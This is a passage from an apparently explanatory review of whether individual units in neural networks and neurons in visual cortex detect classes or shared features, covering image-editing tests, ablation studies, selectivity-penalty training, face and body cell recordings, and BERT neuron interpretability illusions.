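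Rott Shaham and colleagues came closer to this with real units in ResNet-18. They trained the network on generated pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, and tested it on pictures with the backgrounds switched. They selected the 50 most informative units in the last hidden layer and asked MAIA which ones responded to a single breed regardless of background. It chose 22. They then trained a simple classifier on different sets of units, using only the original pairings of breed and background:

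| Units used | Accuracy with switched backgrounds |
|---|---|
| all 512 (the original network) | 73.1% |
| the 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen statistically | 75.7% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

This is good evidence that the units MAIA chose depended less on the background than the alternatives did. It does not show that the 22 units detect breeds, because a unit that responded to a breed's coat would also work whatever the background.

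The method is still fairly expensive and unreliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports costs of about $65 to describe 100 units in ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 in a vision transformer, even with a cheaper model than GPT-4V. The first attempt failed to produce descriptions for about 10 of the ResNet-50 units and about 20 of the transformer units. Rott Shaham and colleagues also warn that MAIA sometimes tries to confirm its first idea or draws conclusions from too few images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA with similar editing tools, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version that can run on smaller models to label sparse autoencoder features.

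### When an edit changes too much

All these tests assume that an edit changes only what the researcher intended. MAIA's editing program sometimes left an object in place, removed the wrong one or altered too much of the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that it helped to ask for a replacement, such as a plain shirt, instead of asking the program to remove a bow tie. Simpler edits also have side effects. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling tiles creates new edges where the tiles meet, and that a smoothing filter can affect a network in ways unrelated to texture.

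Editing a picture to remove a dog's fur is especially risky, because an image generator that has seen few shaved poodles may draw a naturally short-haired breed instead. If the unit then stops responding, either the missing fur or the change of breed could be the cause. People who know the breeds should therefore check the edited pictures without seeing the unit's activations. The generator could also leave some fur on the ears, or draw a furry cushion with something like a face.

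A control edit can measure the effect of the editing process. The researcher asks the same program to redraw the dog with its fur unchanged. Suppose this lowers the activation from 40 to 34, while redrawing the dog without fur lowers it to 12. About 6 of the 28 points lost may be due to the redrawing, which leaves 22 for the fur. The control should alter about as much of the picture as the fur removal does, since a smaller edit would probably affect the activation less.

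Using several methods also helps, because they are unlikely to fail in the same way. Photographs of real dogs before and after grooming contain no software artefacts, but the pose and lighting may differ. Generated edits can keep the pose and lighting the same but may change the breed. If the unit's activation falls sharply in both sets of pictures, the loss of fur is a much more likely cause than a change in pose, lighting or breed.

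## Removing or suppressing selective units

Recording a unit's activation can show what makes it fire, but not whether the network uses that activation. To find out, researchers remove the unit and see which images the network then gets wrong. They call this ablation, or lesioning in work influenced by neuroscience. A unit may respond reliably to fur and still have almost no effect on the network's answers, because later layers give it small weights or because other units carry the same information.

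### How removing a unit changes an answer

Researchers usually remove a unit by fixing its activation at zero for every image. The effect is easiest to calculate for a unit in the last hidden layer. If the unit's activation for image x is a(x), and its weight to the output for class c is w(c), removing it changes the score for that class by

change = −w(c) × a(x)

Removing a unit changes a correct answer only if another class then scores higher than the correct one. Suppose a network shown a picture of a terrier gives "terrier" a score of 12 and "bear" a score of 9, and a fur unit has an activation of 4. If the unit's weights are 0.5 to "terrier" and 0.25 to "bear", removing it leaves scores of 10 and 8, and the network is still right. If its weight to "terrier" is 1.5 instead, the scores become 6 and 8, and the network answers "bear".

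The formula also shows that removing a unit cannot change the network's output for an image on which the unit's activation is already zero. For example, if a fur unit is inactive for clipped dogs, removing it doesn't change how the network classifies them.

The results depend on the value at which a unit's activation is fixed. Morcos and colleagues tried fixing units at their average activation in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and this did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero. This is probably because many units are inactive for most images, so fixing them at their average adds a false signal for those images. The researchers used zero in their other ablation experiments.

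### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity index. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so selective units mattered barely more than others. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

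Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Martin offers two explanations. The first is that early units detect simple features, such as lines at a certain angle, which are useful for many classes, so these units have low class selectivity but high importance. The second is that early layers have fewer channels (64 in the first layer of this network and 512 in the last), so each channel makes up a larger share of its layer.

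If the first explanation is right, we would expect this result from feature detectors. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units "may be misleading", but noted that they had not measured feature selectivity.

They also found that, as units were removed, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned the true labels. They attribute this to memorising taking up more of a network's capacity, so that removing any unit is more likely to interfere with something the network needs.

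### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on a few classes drops sharply. In a network with 365 equally common classes, if accuracy on one class falls to zero, overall accuracy falls by less than 0.3 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on the Places collection of scenes.

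One unit in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. With 200 test images per class, the network got 46 fewer youth hostel images and 30 fewer bedroom images right, which is about half of its net loss of roughly 146 images. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs.

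The same happened with a unit that responds to wheels in the AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Removing it hardly changed overall accuracy, but the three classes whose accuracy fell most all have wheels as an important part.

For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer of the scene network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of this could be chance, since the largest of 365 changes will usually look large. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random mixtures of units, which lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing individual units did.

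The damage from removing units is easier to explain if they detect features shared by several classes than if each detects a single class. Removing a unit that detected only bedrooms should do little harm to the recognition of youth hostels, whereas removing a bed unit should harm the recognition of both. Zhou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a given unit. The classifiers were right for 38.7% of units when given the unit's overlap with about 1,200 visual concepts and for 38.1% when given its class selectivity for all 365 classes, so the two kinds of information were about equally useful.

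However, a unit that responded to bedrooms and youth hostels as classes would cause the same losses. Measuring damage by class does not remove the confounding, because most bedrooms in the test photographs presumably have beds. It would help to divide the images of each class by whether the feature is visible:

| Test image | Removing a bed unit | Removing a unit for bedrooms and youth hostels |
|---|---|---|
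| Bedroom with the bed in view | may cause an error | may cause an error |
| Bedroom with the bed out of view | no effect | may cause an error |

Recording the unit's activation for the same two groups of pictures would distinguish between the hypotheses more directly, because removing the unit causes an error only if the unit is active and the network depends on it.

### The preferred class and the damaged class

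If a unit detects one class, removing that unit should usually harm the network's classification of that class most. Martin tested this in a small convolutional network with 704 hidden units, which classified 76% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The most damaged class was the class the unit was most selective for in only 17% to 31% of units, depending on how Martin measured selectivity and damage. Picking one of the ten classes at random would give a match about 10% of the time.

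Four units show how varied the results were. The losses are shares of the images that the intact network had classified correctly.

| Unit | Most selective for | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, channel 10 | horses | lost 77% of deer and 15% of all images |
| Layer 2, channel 2 | cars | lost 52% of dogs and 15% of all images |
| Layer 4, channel 58 (highest precision in the network, 0.97) | cars | lost 15% of cars and 2% of all images |
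| Fully connected unit 92 (highest maximum informedness, 0.72) | cars | no substantial loss |

Martin then looked for specialised units, defined as those whose removal made the network misclassify more than 5% of the images it had previously classified correctly in one class, while all the other classes together accounted for less than half of the total losses. Only 36 of the 704 units qualified. Their average class selectivity was below the network's average on all three measures. For at most 15 of them, the class most damaged by the removal was also the class the unit was most selective for.

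Zhou's group had found much more specialisation than Martin did, and Martin suggests that the size of the task explains the difference. AlexNet has about 26 hidden units for each of the 365 scene classes, while Martin's network has about 70 for each of its ten classes, so fewer of them need to specialise. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) also reports a weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude, between a unit's class selectivity and the damage to its worst-hit class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

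A feature can be most common in one class but matter most for recognising another. For example, horses might most strongly activate a unit that responds to brown bodies with long legs, but the network could also recognise horses by their manes and depend on this unit mainly for deer. Nobody has shown that Martin's horse-preferring channel works this way, but it would explain why removing the channel mostly harmed the recognition of deer, which a unit that detected only horses would not explain.

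*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports similarly varied effects from removing units in a network trained on handwritten digits. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and affected many digits. Removing other units mainly affected a single digit or a small group, such as 1, 6 and 9. The units that affected a group may respond to something those digits share.

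### Units that cover for each other

A unit can also seem unimportant because other units have the same effect. Suppose three units that respond to fur each add 4 points to the lead of "terrier" over the next class, and the total lead is 7. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 3, so the network still classifies the image correctly, and testing the units one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Removing two puts "terrier" 1 point behind, and the network misclassifies the image.

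Training with dropout encourages this kind of redundancy. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off during training.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, studied redundancy in a recurrent network where they knew the features. The network had 200 hidden units and learned to repeat lists of made-up words. Each word had three letters, one from each of three sets of ten, and some "letters" were pairs such as "ea". Training used 300 of the 1,000 possible words.

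Thirty-three units passed the localist test for a letter, with a gap of more than 0.1. Of these, 29 switched on for their letter and four switched off. This selectivity held for all 1,000 words, including the 700 the network had never seen, so the units had learned letters rather than particular words.

They then removed each of the 33 units in turn and tested the network on every word. If the network depended entirely on one unit for a letter, removing that unit should make it fail on all the words with that letter and no others. Removing one of the 29 units that a letter switched on almost never made the network fail on words without that letter, and on average made it fail on only 25% of the words with it. Only the removal of the unit for "i" made the network fail on every word with the unit's letter.

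For two of the four units that a letter switched off, removal made the network fail on 97% to 100% of the words without that letter. These units therefore helped represent every letter except one, and their activations alone would not have shown this.

High selectivity did not make a unit more important:

| Unit | Letter | Selectivity | Words with the letter that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | i | 0.99 | 0% |
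| 56 | x | 0.86 | 0% |
| 170 | ea | 0.86 | 16% |
| 152 | i | 0.42 | 100% |
| 183 | f | 0.36 | 81% |

Removing one of the five units with a selectivity of at least 0.8 caused, on average, only about 3% of the relevant words to fail. Bowers and colleagues suggest that unit 152 may have compensated for the loss of unit 155, since both respond to "i". But unit 155 evidently could not compensate for the loss of unit 152, even though it separated words with an "i" from the rest almost perfectly. Unit 56 was the only selective unit for "x", so without it the network must have relied on less selective units.

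These results weaken a common argument against feature detectors, that a unit doesn't detect a feature if removing the unit does no damage. Unit 155 responds to a known feature with almost no errors, yet removing it has no effect. Likewise, if removing a supposed fur unit from an image network did no damage, that would be only weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to fur.

### Removing groups

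Removing several units at once partly compensates for redundancy between units. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit's loss would lower accuracy on a chosen class the most. On average, removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the researchers selected the units by how much removing them lowered accuracy.

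*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* reports an even stronger effect. Removing as few as 20 units could destroy a network's ability to detect a class, while removing the layer's other 492 units instead left accuracy on that class mostly intact. The units that mattered for the most classes also best matched concepts people can name. This is good evidence that classes share features, since a unit that detected only one class would have no obvious use for many others.

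In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested which groups of units matter for a class. For each class, they divided the units in every layer into 16 equal groups according to two averages: how much more the units responded to the class than to other images, and how active they were overall. They removed one group at a time and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

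In all four networks tested, removing the group of units that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG-16, removing other groups mostly had little effect. The damage varied greatly between classes. Removing the most selective and active group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by almost 300 places, but removing a group from any layer never pushed "junco", a kind of bird, down by more than 60.

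Removing a unit with tiny activations usually has little effect, but the class selectivity index does not account for activation size. A unit that averages 40 for one class and 2 for the others has an index of 0.90, and so does a unit that averages 0.2 and 0.01. Hayne and colleagues think this may be why earlier studies found such a weak link between selectivity and importance.

They also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify a class from the activations of each group. The probes worked well on groups that preferred the class and on those that preferred other classes. But removing the groups that preferred other classes did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class. So a group of units can contain plenty of information about a class even when the network does not need that information to recognise the class.

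These experiments measure which classes units prefer, so the group of units most selective for a furry dog breed and most active on it could contain dog detectors, fur detectors or both.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network that has learned to work with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the training. Networks learn by minimising a number called the loss, which is normally a measure of classification error. Leavitt and Morcos used

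loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity index)

They averaged the index over the channels in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer. A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

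| α | Average class selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as normal |

A moderate reduction in selectivity improved accuracy by two points, and lowering selectivity to a third of its normal level did no harm. In ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two points. Raising selectivity was much more harmful. ResNet-18's accuracy fell even with the smallest reward tested, and it dropped to about 25% with α at 5.

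A network could have avoided the penalty by moving its class selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. Selectivity fell in these combinations too, so the networks had not simply moved it. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best combinations were about as selective as in networks trained without the penalty. This makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes using the outputs of these layers.

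In a summary of this research, Meta AI (2020) adds that less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to deliberately altered images.

### What the penalty leaves open

These experiments are strong evidence that image networks can classify well without strongly class-selective hidden units. They don't rule out class detectors in normal networks, because a network may develop such units even if it could classify well without them. But the typical unit in the normal networks tested here was far from a class detector. An index of 0.35 means that a unit's top class activates it only about twice as strongly as the other classes do on average.

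The penalty affects feature detectors unevenly. A unit that detects a feature equally common in every class has an index of zero, so the penalty does not affect it. A unit that responds equally to 60 furry classes out of 200, and to nothing else, has an index of 0.54, so the penalty discourages it. If the same unit also responded to wheels in another 40 classes, its index would fall to 0.34. The penalty could therefore encourage polysemantic units. A lower average index could mean either that a network has fewer feature detectors or that it has combined several features in each unit.

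Other evidence suggests that some kinds of feature selectivity are useful. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that convolutional networks whose units were more selective for the orientation of lines and edges tended to generalise better. Removing the most orientation-selective units also did more damage than removing less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos point out that orientation is much less abstract than a class, so Ukita's findings do not contradict their own.

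In a similar experiment for fur, the loss would penalise the difference between a unit's responses to furry and clipped animals of the same breeds, instead of the class selectivity index. If this made the network much worse at recognising furry breeds, it would show that the network needs units that respond to fur, whichever classes those units respond to most.

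## Recordings from visual cortex

Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain cells that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or particular people. They have far less data because they can record from a cell for only a limited time, so they can test each cell with hundreds or thousands of pictures but not millions. But they have studied in detail why cells that seem selective for one class also respond to things outside it, and some of their methods work on artificial units.

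### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from cells in and around the hippocampus, a memory area that receives input from visual cortex. They used electrodes that surgeons had implanted in eight patients with epilepsy to find out where their seizures began. One cell responded more to each of the seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own than to any of the other 80 pictures. On those 87 pictures, it would pass the localist test that every unit in AlexNet's last three hidden layers failed.

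Another patient had a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of other people as Catwoman. As with the spider unit in CLIP, the response to a written name rules out a shared colour, texture or outline as the explanation. In a third case, a small group of cells responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched the patient's belief about the building.

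Such cells were a minority. Of 993 signals, each from one cell or a few neighbouring ones, 132 responded to at least one picture. Only 51 of these responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object, and eight of the 51 did so for two subjects.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell represents one person, because if a cell responded to only one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find that thing in half an hour. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 people, places and objects, and each cell responds to only one of them. A session with 94 pictures would have about a 0.5% chance of including the right one for any given cell. With about 47 signals per session, the researchers would find a responsive cell in only about one session in five. The actual average was six responsive signals per session, although this figure is inflated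 because the researchers chose many of the pictures after seeing that they had drawn responses in a first session.

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this argument in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* to estimate that a typical cell responds to about 0.54% of the things a person can recognise. For someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, that is about 50 to 150 things per cell. The true average could be lower, because electrodes tend to miss cells that hardly ever fire.

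According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, researchers later found that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in the television series *Friends*. The cell may therefore respond to the series or to a group of associated people, which seven photographs of Aniston alone could not have shown.

### Are face cells specific to faces?

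Face cells respond more to faces than to other objects. In macaques, many of them cluster in small regions called face patches. These are in the inferotemporal cortex, a large area involved in recognising objects. Researchers have mostly tested face cells with faces, which makes it hard to tell whether the cells respond to faces as such or to features that are more common in faces.

Kasper Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, recorded from cells in and around macaque face patches while showing the monkeys hundreds of faces and other objects. The cells' responses to non-face objects were graded, and the researchers could use these responses alone to predict how strongly the cells preferred faces. Features of networks trained to classify general objects explained this link, but colour and simple shape properties, such as roundness, did not.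 Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, report that a model fitted only to the cells' responses to non-face images could predict their responses to faces.

Vinken's group concluded that face cells are tuned to directions in a general space of object features. In the usual model of this kind, a cell's response is

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

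where the f values are an image's features, taken from a late layer of a network, and the c values are the cell's weights, which together form its "preferred axis". Suppose a cell has a weight of 2 for roundness and 3 for looking animate. A face that scores 4 and 5 on these features produces a response of 23, a clock that scores 4 and 0 produces 8, and a pencil that scores 0 on both produces nothing. Researchers would call this a face cell, but nothing in the formula refers to faces.

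Graded responses to objects rule out only a strict face detector, because a face detector with spillover could also produce them. Other experiments make spillover less plausible. Lappe and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Bardon and colleagues used an image generator to find pictures that strongly activated face cells. People did not rate these pictures as face-like.

Illusory faces, such as a pepper that seems to be grimacing, provide another test. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared 100 pictures of illusory faces with 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without an apparent face. Some recording sites in the macaques' inferotemporal cortex preferred the illusory faces, and they still responded after the researchers scrambled the pictures so that people no longer saw a face. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque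 anterior face patches* reports similar results for real faces. When researchers swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of photographed macaques, the cells responded mainly to individual parts and hardly at all to particular combinations.

Human recordings look more face-specific. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* found 753 electrode contacts in 44 patients that responded more to human faces than to objects. Only 162 (21.5%) also responded more to face-like objects than to other objects. But face-like objects have the layout of a face without skin or real eyes, so a contact near cells that respond to skin or eyes would also respond only to human faces. Each contact also combines the activity of many cells.

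A face cell's response can depend on what is next to the face. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face cells in two macaques responded to the part of a picture where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even if another object was there. Someone who cropped the picture to that object might wrongly conclude that the object had face-like features.

### A code that switches for faces

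The best evidence against the purely general account comes from *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026). If a face cell has one preferred axis, its responses to faces and its responses to objects should give the same axis. Shi and colleagues tested this in three macaques with up to 2,000 faces and 1,392 objects. They described each image by 60 features derived from AlexNet's layer fc6.

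A cell's face axis and object axis were almost unrelated. Across 151 cells in one face patch, the correlation between the face and object weights was 0.16 for the most important feature and −0.07 for the next. The object axes mostly pointed towards the region of the feature space where faces lie, whereas the face axes pointed in many directions. A cell's object axis explained none of the differences in its responses to different faces. When the researchers did the same analysis on artificial units in fc6, which have a single axis by construction, the face and object axes were correlated, so the method does not seem to create the difference.

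They then calculated the axes separately for each 20-millisecond window. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the face and object axes were aligned, and the faces furthest along the object axis excited a cell most. Soon afterwards, the same faces excited the cell least. This reversal was clear in 62% of the cells and did not happen for objects. Cells also developed new preferences, such as for the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin, and the activity of a large group of cells became more useful for telling faces apart.

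A strong response was not enough to cause the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without faces excited the cells more than some faces did, but only the faces triggered it. Some degraded faces triggered it despite exciting the cells relatively weakly. Monkey faces also triggered it reliably, while dog faces had variable effects and illusory faces had weaker effects.

These results are compatible with much of what Vinken's group found, because the group did not analyze early and late responses separately. A general axis can explain why a cell prefers faces to objects, but not how its responses to different faces vary after the first 100 milliseconds. The switch is good evidence that the cortex processes faces in a special way. It is weaker evidence that face cells respond to the class regardless of appearance, because a particular arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth could trigger the switch,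 and the later preferences are for features of faces. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues that researchers should give up the strict idea that a cell always responds to the same things.

### Why objects excite body cells

Lappe and colleagues developed a way to find the features behind unexpected responses. They applied it to body cells, which lie near the face patches and respond more to bodies than to objects. Their method works as follows:

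1. Record responses to pictures of bodies. The researchers used 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in different poses.
2. Run the same pictures through a trained image network, here a ResNet-50, and find the weights on its features that best predict the responses. This step uses no pictures of objects.
3. Choose an object that strongly excites the cells, and find the body picture most similar to it. The comparison counts each feature in proportion to its weight, so it ignores features that don't affect the prediction.
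4. Score each feature by how active it is in both pictures and how much it matters to the prediction.
5. For each feature, calculate which pixels in each picture would change it most. Add these maps together, weighted by the scores from step 4, and lay the result over the two pictures.

If a(i) is the activation of feature i in the object picture, b(i) its activation in the body picture and w(i) its weight, the score is

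score(i) = a(i) · b(i) · w(i)² / (‖a·w‖ × ‖b·w‖)

where ‖a·w‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared products a(i)w(i), and ‖b·w‖ is the same for b. The scores add up to the similarity used in step 3, which is at most 1. Here is an invented example with three features:

| Feature | Weight | Activation for a rake | Activation for a body with an outstretched arm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
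| long, thin part | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.94 |
| rounded part | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 |
| shiny surface | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The map would highlight the rake's handle and the arm. The shiny surface has the highest activation for the rake, but it doesn't count because it has no weight and the body lacks it. The total brightness of a map cannot exceed the similarity of the two pictures, so pairs with little in common produce faint maps.

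The researchers recorded from two body-selective regions in two macaques. Although they had fitted the models only to bodies, the predictions for objects correlated significantly with the real responses at 93.7% of recording sites in one region and 95.3% in the other. This shows that body cells respond to some of the same features in bodies and objects, but a significant correlation can be weak. The researchers had chosen objects that the models predicted would produce especially strong or weak responses, which probably made correlations easier to detect.

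Most of the maps highlighted parts of bodies. Long structures on objects matched arms and shoulders, and other object parts matched legs, tails, heads or torsos. Some sites responded to stubby objects, which matched crouching poses with no limbs sticking out. Maps from different sites could highlight different parts of the same object, such as one resembling a leg and another resembling a torso. In most of the examples shown, the object excited the site more than the average body did. This is hard to explain if the site detects bodies and its response to objects is only a weaker side effect, although comparing a selected object with an average body favours the object.

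For some objects that strongly excited a site, the method found no features shared with any of the most effective body pictures. The site may have responded to a feature that the computer-generated macaque lacked, or the model may have missed something. Lappe and colleagues suggest checking the maps by showing the monkeys only the highlighted fragments. This test would be valuable because the maps directly show only what affects the model, not what affects the cells.

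Another weakness of the formula is that it squares the weights, so a shared feature with a negative weight, which suppresses the cell, gets a positive score just like one that excites it.

### Features that suppress a cell

Suppression is common in V4, a middle stage of visual processing. Researchers recorded from 394 V4 neurons in two macaques and built a network model of each neuron. The models of 205 neurons predicted responses to new images well enough to use. The researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through these models and looked at the images that activated each neuron most and least.

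Most of these neurons had graded responses and fired at a moderate rate even when the monkey saw only a grey screen. One kind of feature raised this rate and another lowered it. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to one arrangement of curved contours and fall below its grey-screen rate for a particular texture. The least activating images for a neuron resembled each other about as much as the most activating ones did, so they had more in common than the absence of the preferred feature.

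For each neuron, the researchers measured how similar other images were to its most and least activating images. Together, the two similarities explained an average of 23% of the variation in the graded neurons' predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced both. The other neurons fired strongly for only a few images, and only similarity to the most activating image helped explain their predicted responses. These figures are based on the models' predictions, but recordings supported the main finding. The test image with the lowest predicted response for a graded neuron usually did push that neuron below its normal firing rate.

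Artificial units can have suppressive features too, since their weights can be negative, but ReLU hides many of the effects. Suppose fur adds 25 to a unit's sum, water subtracts 20 and the bias is −10. An image of a dry otter then produces an activation of 15, while an image of a swimming otter produces a sum of −5, which ReLU turns into 0. Someone who tested only images of swimming otters might conclude that the unit doesn't respond to fur. Looking at the images with the lowest sums before ReLU would help reveal the effect of water.

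### Categories in cortex and in networks

A model can develop a preference for a category that was absent from its training pictures. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes models trained to predict human brain activity in two areas, one that prefers faces and one that prefers bodies. When the researchers removed all faces or all bodies from the training pictures, the models still preferred the missing category, though somewhat less precisely. The researchers suggest that the models learned what excites each area from circles, elongated curves and similar shapes in the other pictures. Because these models were trained on brain responses, they are better evidence about the brain than the AlexNet that Xu and colleagues trained without faces.

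Prince and colleagues (2024) found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words in a network trained without category labels. Removing each group impaired recognition of different categories. A network can therefore develop specialised units without a built-in rule for faces. If removing units impairs recognition of a category, that does not show that the units detect the category itself.

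Features in the brain may also be less visual than features in networks. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) used brain scans of three people viewing pictures from hundreds of categories to measure how selectively the inferotemporal cortex responded to each category. They then tried to predict this selectivity from properties that people use when judging objects. A few properties explained selectivity in the brain, and most of these were semantic, meaning they concern what an object is or means. Explaining selectivity in image networks took more properties, most of them visual. When categories were ranked by selectivity, the rankings for the brain and the networks matched only moderately, so findings about face cells are weak evidence about what a particular artificial unit detects.

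### What carries over to artificial units

The method of Lappe and colleagues also works well on artificial neurons. They tested it on six they had built to prefer airplanes, lamps, chairs, bodies, plants or pots, and the maps highlighted features common to each category. For a unit that prefers five furry dog breeds, a researcher could start with a sheepskin rug that activates it, find the dog picture whose relevant features are most similar to the rug's, and see whether the map highlights the dog's coat. If the unit is in a fully connected layer, the researcher could use its actual weights instead of estimating them from recordings. The map would show where the shared feature is but not exactly what it is, since the rug and the coat might share a colour as well as a texture. Editing each separately would distinguish their effects.

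Artificial networks also avoid many of the practical limits of recording from a brain. Shi and colleagues showed each picture for 150 milliseconds, with an equal pause after each. At that rate, showing a monkey all 1.28 million ImageNet training images once would take about 107 hours. A cell's response to the same picture also varies, so the researchers repeated most pictures about ten times. An artificial unit normally gives the same activation every time it receives the same image, and researchers can record every unit in the network for every image. For an artificial version of the Aniston cell, they could search millions of pictures for other triggers and wouldn't need to estimate how many they had missed.

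Testing a network unit on every available image would not separate a response to dogs from a response to fur. But researchers can keep adding edited images and images of new species for as long as they like, whereas Quian Quiroga and colleagues had about half an hour with each patient and could not be sure of finding the same cell again a few hours later.

The switch in face cells has no direct equivalent in AlexNet or ResNet-50, because these networks process an image in a single pass and each unit has only one activation, or one map of activations, per image. Shi and colleagues attribute the switch to connections between cells within the same area, and they reproduced it in a network model whose units inhibit one another. In networks with such connections, researchers would have to determine what a unit responds to at each step.

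## Units and sparse features in language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its units has an activation for every token. Most text has no class labels, but the same problem arises. Suppose a unit's strongest activations all come from recipes. It may respond to cooking as a topic, to a few words that are common in recipes, such as "tablespoon" and "simmer", or to a pattern, such as a number followed by a measure. Testing more recipes would not distinguish these readings, but other texts would:

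| Text | If it responds to the topic | If it responds to the words | If it responds to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| a recipe | active | active | active |
| a story about frying an egg, without those words or any measures | active | inactive | inactive |
| a spelling list with "tablespoon" and "simmer" | inactive | active | inactive |
| a medicine label with doses in milligrams | inactive | inactive | active |

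### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a unit can seem to mean something different in each collection of text. BERT is a language model Google released in 2018. Its final layer summarises each sentence in 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels.

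Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, it responded most to sentences that described events and began with a date. In the novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing how it had been chosen.

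| Ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| most activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions, which are random mixtures of all 768 neurons, produced patterns as often as individual neurons did, so a clear pattern in ten sentences is very weak evidence that a neuron detects anything in particular. In AlexNet, however, Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than individual units did.

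BERT neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets. This figure probably comes from only a handful of neurons, because the 25 sets are spread over all four datasets.

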